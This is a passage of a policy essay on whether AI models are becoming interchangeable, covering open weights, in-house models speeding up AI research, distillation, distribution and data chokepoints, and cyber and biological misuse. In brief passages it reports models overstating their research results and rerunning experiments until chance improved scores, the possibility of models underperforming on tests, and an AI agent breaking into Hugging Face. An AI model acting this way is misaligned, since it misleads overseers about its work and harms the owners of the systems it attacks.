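Open-weight developers pay for training and then let other companies sell the result. They need a reason to keep doing this, and the reason can disappear. Meta, for example, kept Muse Spark closed. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, adds that Alibaba increasingly offers new models first, and sometimes only, through its API. Moonshot AI added a condition to the Kimi K2.6 licence that requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in its product.

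These are a few examples, and there are counterexamples. DeepSeek made its licences more permissive, OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Moonshot AI later published Kimi K3. Open releases continued, but developers were attaching more conditions and sometimes holding back their best work.

China has its own reasons to keep sharing models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, describes the country as having gone "all in" on open source. According to The News, the commission believes that sharing models helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with limited compute, and that using AI throughout industry produces data for improving the models. These reasons apply while China is behind, but a Chinese company that took the lead would have more to lose by giving its model away. In July, Beijing was already considering limits on exporting open weights.

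If every developer stopped releasing open models tomorrow, the best open model would go from about four months behind the frontier to 16 months behind within a year, less any improvement users made by retraining it. Alderson warns that closed developers could then charge more, because customers could no longer threaten to switch to an open model.

### The model that stays inside the laboratory

A developer doesn't have to sell its best model. It can sell an older version while its own researchers use the best one to build its successor. The models on the market could then be interchangeable while one company moved further ahead. This is the hardest case for the argument that commoditization reduces concentrations of power, because neither price competition nor open weights affect a model that nobody outside the company can use.

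Anthropic is the best-documented example. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarises the study, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

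The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered the acceleration from the models on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one sudden jump, at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are added. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".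 Anthropic evidently values knowing how to make the next model more than any single set of weights it sells access to, and commoditization does nothing to spread that knowledge.

Anthropic has committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. The company stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

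Commoditization might even encourage developers to keep their best models for internal use. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it, distil it and undercut its price, and the faster they catch up, the less the release earns. But withholding a model is expensive too. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and its customers pay high prices mainly for its newest models. A company in that position can't easily withhold its best model for years. It can still use each new model internally for some months before selling it, so that its researchers always have a better model than its customers do.

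### When a lag of months matters

A four-month lag is harmless if others can catch up before the leader does anything they can't undo. A company whose customer service agent is four months behind may lose some sales. The same lag could be decisive if the leader used the time to break into the systems that would otherwise restrain it, or to extend its lead until nobody could catch up.

How much progress a four-month gap represents also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose an open-weight developer starts four months behind a leading laboratory. If one unit is a month's progress at the pace before AI helped with research, the starting gap is four units. The table gives the gap a year later in four cases.

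| What happens during the year | Gap in units | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old pace | 4 | 4 |
| The leader's pace doubles at once, the follower's doubles four months later | 8 | 4 |
| The leader's pace doubles at once, the follower's stays the same | 16 | 8 |
| The leader's pace doubles at once and again every four months, and the follower makes each change four months later | 32 | 4 |

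In the last case, the gap grows to eight times its original size even though the follower is never more than four months behind, so tracking only the lag in months would miss the change. The follower does much better if it can speed up its own research at the same time as the leader, which is an argument for spreading models that are good at research. The follower would still need compute for the experiments.

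The last case assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Ho and Whitfill, who studied this for Epoch AI, warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it. If ideas get harder to find, or if experiments have to wait for chips, the leader's pace could level off and followers would have time to catch up.

### Can AI do the research?

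In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time and instructions to invent a better post-training method. The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human scientists had recently published that method, and neither model had seen it.

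Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more effective than they were, so a human would have had to check everything.

Newer models still could not fully match the human method, even with prior knowledge of it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues from two case studies that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not.

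These results are compatible with METR's, because an AI assistant that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Epoch AI also tested only one research problem, using commercially available models, so a laboratory's internal model might have done better. For now, a leading laboratory still needs its human researchers, whom rivals can hire. It would no longer need them if AI could do the whole job.

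*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

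METR's study was the largest reason for the change. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). The forecasters extended several trends from there. One, based on employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, gave mid-2028, and others gave dates in the second half of 2027. Their main model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

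The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on the same estimate from one company. Lifland and colleagues' earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November 2026, even in its most aggressive version. They take this as a sign that progress is faster than they thought, but it also shows that their model was unreliable. They published quickly and acknowledge possible errors. Still, a four-month lag would be far more dangerous under their forecast than under a slower one, and nobody outside the laboratories has the information to rule their forecast out.

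### What distillation can do about it

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, is one reason the lag has stayed so short. The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI also alleged to Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek had continued to copy from ChatGPT over the previous year. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and the committees want tougher rules, so neither is neutral.

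American companies such as Airbnb rely on Chinese developers for open-weight models. If the accusations are right, those developers in turn rely partly on answers from American models to train their own. Blocking this practice, called distillation, would protect the American lead, but it would also slow the development of the best open models available to American businesses.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so competitors can't begin to distil a model until its developer puts it on sale. If a laboratory uses a model privately for three months and competitors need four more to match it after release, they are seven months behind the laboratory's own researchers, even though the published comparison shows a lag of four. The student also needs a capable base model to start from, as Alderson notes, and someone has to pay to train that. The teacher's answers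 reveal what it can do but very little about how its developer trained it.

Theft has no such limits. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The company would then lose its exclusive hold on the model, but only one more government would gain access, and it would have no reason to share the model with anyone else.

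## Distribution and data as sources of control

Even if dozens of companies could build frontier models, each would still need a way to reach users. Many people use the assistant that comes with their phone, browser or office software without ever comparing models. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) lists four chokepoints that could let large technology companies pick the winners in AI: distribution, data, compute and access to models.

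### How people come to use a model

A phone usually has one assistant that starts when its owner holds down a button. A browser sends searches typed in the address bar to one search engine, which may now answer with AI. An accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet can click on Microsoft's Copilot without opening another website or uploading the file. The employer may have approved only Copilot, because another supplier would mean another contract and security review. An assistant linked to an existing account may already have the user's emails, calendar and past conversations.

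These conveniences matter more when commoditization makes models alike. People will go to some trouble to get a much better model, but they have little reason to change a default for one that is equally good.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly total includes people who don't use the app every week. Google could promote Gemini on Android phones and to people who already had Google accounts. OpenAI had no operating system or office software when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, so its success is the best evidence that a newcomer can overcome defaults. But ChatGPT was far better than any other chatbot the public could use then, an advantage that a newcomer with a commodity model would lack.

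ChatGPT has since become a kind of default itself. In a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 67% used ChatGPT and 48% used Gemini. Only 9% of ChatGPT's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31% of Claude's, which suggests many people start with ChatGPT. But 82% of respondents used at least two models.

Investors also seem to value distribution. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices before and after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly develop models, lost 35% and 17% of their value. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses to sell them through, lost about 1% each, and the phone maker Xiaomi gained 4%. Other news also moved markets on those days, and diversified companies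 depend less on any one product, so distribution explains only part of the difference.

### The Google search case

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive deals. Google has appealed, arguing that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Google's search engine may well have been the best, but the company had little reason to pay so much if everyone would have chosen it anyway.

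By the time Mehta decided on remedies, AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from promoting its AI products in the same way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone manufacturers to install Gemini to get the Play Store or any other Google app, and from paying them to leave out a competitor's AI product. Deals to install or promote Gemini can last no more than a year, and if Google pays Apple to make Gemini a default, Apple must remain free to promote competing products.

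Google asked to be allowed to offer Maps or YouTube only to manufacturers that also distributed Gemini, arguing that it had no market power in AI. Judge Mehta refused, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google "cannot be permitted to replay its illegal conduct with its GenAI products". However, he limited the rules on AI to products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, so the rules don't cover AI features that do other jobs in Gmail or Google Photos.

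The judgment leaves Google with considerable power over distribution. Mehta declined to ban payments for defaults, require screens that ask users to choose a search engine, or stop Google from favouring its own products. Google can still build Gemini into Chrome and outbid a smaller developer for next year's default on a phone. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that state authorities want the appeals court to ban the payments because, they argue, Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear the appeal as early as December 9, 2026, about six years after the government sued.

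### Influence over what users see

A search engine can show a page of links for the user to compare, but an assistant often gives one answer, so the company that runs it has more influence over what the user learns. That company writes the instructions that accompany each question. It can decide which news sites the assistant consults, whether the assistant recommends one shop or compares several, and which political subjects the assistant avoids. The company can do this with any capable model, including a free one.

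Even a small influence matters when an assistant has so many users. If a change to ChatGPT's instructions altered a decision for one in a thousand weekly users, it would affect 1.2 million people. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change because conversations are private and the same question can produce different answers.

Price competition between models does not remove distributors' influence, and interchangeable models could strengthen it. If a developer objected to a distributor's instructions, the distributor could switch to another model. A government that wanted to shape public opinion could pressure a few distributors instead of many developers. People who use more than one assistant have some protection because they can compare answers, unless the same government has influenced all of those assistants.

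A distributor can also keep a product from the public. Corrigan recalls that AT&T, during its telephone monopoly, invented an answering machine but did not release it because it feared harming its own business. A phone company that earns money from search advertising might likewise be slow to offer an assistant that finds products without showing ads.

### Three kinds of data

Developers train and adapt models with public text, with private or licensed archives, and with records of how people use AI products.

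Developers do not have equal access even to public text, the easiest data to get. Website owners can block a crawler, the program a company uses to collect pages, but they are reluctant to block Google's because it serves both search and AI, and blocking it could reduce their visitors from search. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare that Google's crawler can access 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI's and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft's. Public Knowledge is an advocacy group that wants the court to enforce the remedies against Google without delay. One remedy requires Google to give qualified competitors a list of the pages in its search index, with details such as when it last visited each page. The list would help competitors find pages, but they would still have to collect the text themselves.

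Private archives include newspapers' back issues, hospital scans and companies' internal documents. Each archive is scarce because it has only one owner, but there are many owners, so no AI company controls them all. A publisher can license its articles to several developers, although a rich developer could pay for exclusive rights. For specialised work, commoditized models may strengthen data owners. A hospital with unusual scans can choose among equally good models to analyse them, whereas a developer that wants those scans has to deal with the hospital.

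Usage records show what people asked, which answers they accepted and what they corrected. These records are scarce because a company needs users to produce them, so they accumulate at companies that already have distribution. OpenAI has them for ChatGPT and Google has them for search. A coding tool such as Cursor can record which suggestions programmers accept. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps its records to itself. If it uses a closed model, the developer receives them too, although contracts may limit what the developer can do with them.

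The search judgment treats user data as a source of Google's power. Google must share the user data behind two of the statistical models it uses for search, but not its algorithms or trained language models. Competitors may use the data in their own AI products, and Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should easily remain eligible to receive it. In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal because it was still months from starting, according to MLex (2026). He allowed Google to ask again once a starting date was near.

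It is unclear how long private usage data will protect the companies that hold it. Taboga points out that this depends on how well distillation works and what it costs. A competitor that can train on a strong model's answers may not need the user data that helped to produce them. But distillation would not give the competitor a user's emails and past conversations, so that user could still find it inconvenient to switch.

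### How experience ties a business to a model

A business that builds an application on a model learns where the model fails, which instructions work and how to test it. This experience makes the next model from the same family easier to adapt, but much of it may be useless with a competitor's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses this effect mathematically, assuming that one developer serves a business in one period and a second developer offers an equally capable alternative in the next. By using the first developer's model, the business gets better at adapting that model family, but its use does not make the model more capable.

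The first developer also chooses how much to publish of the weights, documentation and tools that help others adapt its model. Publishing more makes its model cheaper to adapt now, which encourages use. But it also lowers the cost of switching, because the business can reuse some of the published material with the competitor's model.

Suppose a business adapts a developer's model by an amount Q in the first period, and Q also determines how much people use the application. The business learns k from each unit of use, and the developer's openness is η. In the second period, experience divides the cost of adapting the first developer's model by 1 + kQ, and published material divides the cost of adapting the competitor's by 1 + η. If the developers' other terms are the same, the business stays with the first developer when kQ is at least as large as η.

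In one of the paper's examples, the business earns 5 for each unit of use. The developer can charge a fee of 2.5 or 0.5 per unit in the first period, and full openness is 1.5. The paper's formulas then give these results for three strengths of learning:

| Learning (k) | Developer's fee | Openness (η) | Adaptation (Q) | kQ | Business's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 0.31 | Leaves |
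| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 1.41 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the business as a customer would cost the developer too much, so it publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the business leave. When learning is stronger, the developer publishes much less to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use, and the business gains so much experience that it stays even though the developer publishes nearly everything. A very open developer may therefore have customers who are either free to leave or locked in.

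A law requiring full openness could backfire in the last case. The business would leave in the second period, so the developer would have no reason to charge the low fee in the first. Adaptation in the first period would fall from 5.42 to 3.13. It would rise slightly in the second, because the competitor's model would be easier to adapt, but the total benefit to companies and users would fall by about 3%. The paper calls this an "openness trap". In this example, the trap occurs only in the top 4% of the range of learning strengths analyzed, and it can disappear if experience carries over to other models. The trap is therefore a weak argument against openness rules in general.

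Nobody has measured k for a real business. The analysis also assumes that the models are equally capable and that the business does not plan ahead, though a business could limit its dependence by writing tests and software that work with any model.

### Do buyers stay?

Businesses that use routing services do not seem firmly tied to their suppliers. Taboga reports that closed models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled 23%. The two figures cover different groups of models, and OpenRouter's customers probably switch more than most. Use of closed models also kept growing, so many of the tokens in the 2026 total came from additional work rather than from customers who had left closed models.

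Small price differences seem to make few customers switch models. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relationship held for larger differences, a model at a tenth of the price would have only about 12% to 16% more use. Low prices alone therefore can't explain the growth of open-weight models, and their improving quality must also have mattered. The relationship may understate how much buyers care about price, because better models tend to cost more. The study also identified groups of early users who stayed with the same model for a long time.

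Many businesses never have to switch completely from one model to another. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once and that use of a new model levelled off within weeks of its release. Airbnb uses 13 models and prefers the cheap Qwen. It therefore gains experience with several model families, and no single developer can rely on that experience to keep Airbnb as a customer.

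Customers who run the same open-weight model can still prefer one host to another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 77% of default routing settings favoured performance, such as speed, over the lowest price. For these customers, commodity weights do not make the service a commodity, and its speed depends partly on the host's chips.

There is less evidence on consumers. Most people in the survey used several assistants, but that does not mean they had stopped relying on the first one. Someone may try Claude for a difficult question and still use ChatGPT for everything else.

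### Compared with compute

After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. It had attracted those customers without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. A business can add another model within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so compute is a stronger bottleneck today than distribution or data.

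Distribution is the second most important bottleneck, after compute, and could overtake it if chips became plentiful. It is weak for businesses that connect their own software to models, but much stronger for consumers and office workers, who use whichever model comes with the products they already have. Distribution already matters more than compute for influence over public opinion, because a company that only rents out chips does not decide what an assistant tells its users.

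Data is the weakest bottleneck for general-purpose models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek came within months of the frontier without audiences as large as OpenAI's or Google's. Data still matters a great deal in search and in specialised fields where one organisation holds the only good records.

Google is strong in compute, distribution and data. It owns more AI compute than any other company, controls Android and Chrome, and has years of records from a search engine that a court found to be a monopoly. It would keep all these advantages if frontier models became interchangeable.

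## Misuse when capable models are widely held

The fifth premise of the hopeful argument is that wide possession of capable models adds less danger than it removes. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep using it whatever Google or the US government decides, but so can an extortion gang. Whether the premise is true depends on what attackers can do with the models and whether defenders can use them to stop the attacks.

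### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that hosts its own model can repair a weak safeguard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such repair. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. It could have made the same change for every user at once after launch. If it had published the weights, anyone could have kept using the old version.

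Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that publishing weights can't be undone. One person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with thousands who lack the skill to do this themselves, and the developer may never learn of it. They therefore want developers to apply stricter safety limits to open-weight models than to closed ones. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which publishes the GLM models. Z.ai's commercial interest in open weights makes its admission of these risks more credible.

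The cost of computing still keeps some attackers from using the largest models. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This protection weakens as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that only repeats what is in standard chemistry textbooks adds almost none, even if its answers look alarming.

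How much risk a new model appears to add depends on which models it is compared with. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the company's new coding model did no better on biology tests than open models such as gpt-oss and Qwen3-Coder, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases can accumulate as each new model joins the baseline for the next. For example, gpt-oss had scored slightly above earlier open models on some tests before it became part of Meta's baseline. If each of ten releases made attackers 10% more effective than the one before, attackers would end up 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰), even though each increase looked small.

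Moonshot AI uses a looser standard. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, an open model slightly weaker than Anthropic's Mythos 5 would meet this standard. Yet Anthropic gives Mythos only to trusted partners, so the open model could still give criminals an ability they couldn't otherwise get.

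### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. A technically trained novice could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

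The second kind of test simulated an attack on a company's network. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, shorter than the lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

By April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had become much better at hacking than earlier ones, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average,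 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Barry later estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

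The lag also depends on what is measured. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a gap in general capability three months longer than AISI's figure for the same model on short hacking tasks. Half a year is a fair summary for hacking, but no single estimate is very reliable.

A weaker model can still be dangerous if it is cheap. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AISI estimated that a long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Real companies are harder targets than these simulations, which had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of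 the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Developers can try to keep dangerous skills out of a model before they publish it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from the training data but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, and a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne. Even with the filtering, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor, and someone with enough compute could try to train the missing skills back in.

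### Biological weapons

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of the harm an open model could do in the worst case. Earlier developers had mostly checked how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to the risk from a model that others can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) instead reports what happened when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. The assumed attacker was a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing time that could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. Using its best training methods, OpenAI removed the model's tendency to refuse and made two versions, one as good as possible at biology and the other at hacking.

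Neither version reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed o3 model to be below High, and the biology version did worse than o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, the strongest open model in that comparison. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

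METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The result also applies only to gpt-oss. Kimi K3 has more than twenty times as many parameters, and closed models have improved a great deal. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its written tests.

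Open models have probably improved a lot too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If biological skill has kept pace with general skill, the best open models had passed ChatGPT Agent's level by mid-2026. It may not have kept pace, because developers may have filtered out biological data, but filtering does not always work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and this made no clear difference to the model's scores.

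Open-weight models also refuse dangerous requests less often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious refused almost all dangerous biology requests, and no open-weight model came close. Low refusal rates matter less for open models than they would for closed ones, because a determined user can remove an open model's refusals.

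High scores on written tests do not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models help a great deal with information and substantially with design, but have a small and uncertain effect on the whole process from idea to working weapon. Biology has no standard test comparable to AISI's simulated networks. The nearest equivalent is a trial that compares experts working with and without AI, but only Anthropic runs it and nobody else can repeat it. Newer models may also recognise a test and underperform.

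One reason the effect might stay small is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through a complex chemical synthesis. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult laboratory work, though growing a virus requires different skills. AI could also make experts more dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before.

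### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Software defenders can use the same model as attackers. If a model can find a flaw in a hospital's records system, the manufacturer can use the model to find and fix the flaw first, and one fix protects every hospital that installs it. The signatories of the July 2026 open letter, including Microsoft, rely on this when they argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

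An incident that same month supports them. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and its security team needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the commercial models the team tried first refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI, a closed laboratory, traced the attack mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards.

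This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. A developer could instead give vetted security teams a private copy, or an emergency mode without the usual refusals. But vetting takes time, and the small organisations that maintain much of the world's software may never get through it.

Attackers and defenders with equally capable models won't necessarily do equally well. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find many, test each repair and persuade people to install it. A hospital that can't afford to replace old equipment stays vulnerable even if a free model lists every flaw in it.

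Defenders have a much harder problem in biology than in software, because they can't protect people by sending out an update. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but companies would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people while the disease spread. Giving everyone the model would therefore add many potential attackers and relatively few useful defenders. Unlike hackers, however, biological attackers need physical materials, which is an obstacle. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis predicting that restrictions on information and materials would stop some lone attackers, but that stopping states would require deterrence.

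### Whether restriction makes things worse

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models can reduce safety by driving people to suppliers that nobody monitors. Gomes points to American limits on chip exports, which led to smuggling. One network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

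Neither example quite proves the point. Some buyers evade controls by smuggling, but that doesn't show that controls fail overall. Even counting smuggled chips, China had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The employees in the survey wanted help with their work and had convenient alternatives, unlike someone seeking help with a weapon.

The argument about monitoring also has a gap. A person who runs a downloaded model is already unmonitored. If governments restricted open models, some users would move to hosted services, where developers could watch for abuse, and others would turn to foreign or leaked weights, so abuse could become easier or harder to detect overall. Gomes is most convincing when an equally good foreign model is easy to download, because a national ban would then burden law-abiding users and barely slow anyone else. Gomes also notes that customers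 can remove a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets them retrain it, although the developer can at least close their accounts.

### Whether a first disaster would come in time

The blogger Scott Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable but sees no need to ban them yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argued that dangerous abilities will appear first in closed models, which are about six months ahead of open ones. He also thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. In his view, criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments would then ban those models long before the internet collapsed.

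Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should come first and provoke a ban. The best counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between those two stages.

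A rough calculation shows when this matters. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. Suppose attempts occur at random, at a steady average rate. The chance that none occurs during the nine doublings is then:

| Deadliness doubles every | Time from 2 to 1,000 times | No warning, with one attempt every two years | No warning, with two attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
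| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | Under 1% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 22% |

Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the world towards the right-hand column. Even in that column, monthly doubling leaves a one-in-five chance of no warning. The calculation also overstates the chance of a warning, because it counts every attempt as one, including those that fail unnoticed or that nobody connects to AI.

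A ban also can't recall models that people, including attackers, already have. Suppose governments take six months to agree on a ban after the first attack, and developers keep publishing models in the meantime. If the models' deadliness doubles every four months, the last one published before the ban is about three times as deadly as the one used in the attack. If it doubles every month, the last one is 64 times as deadly.

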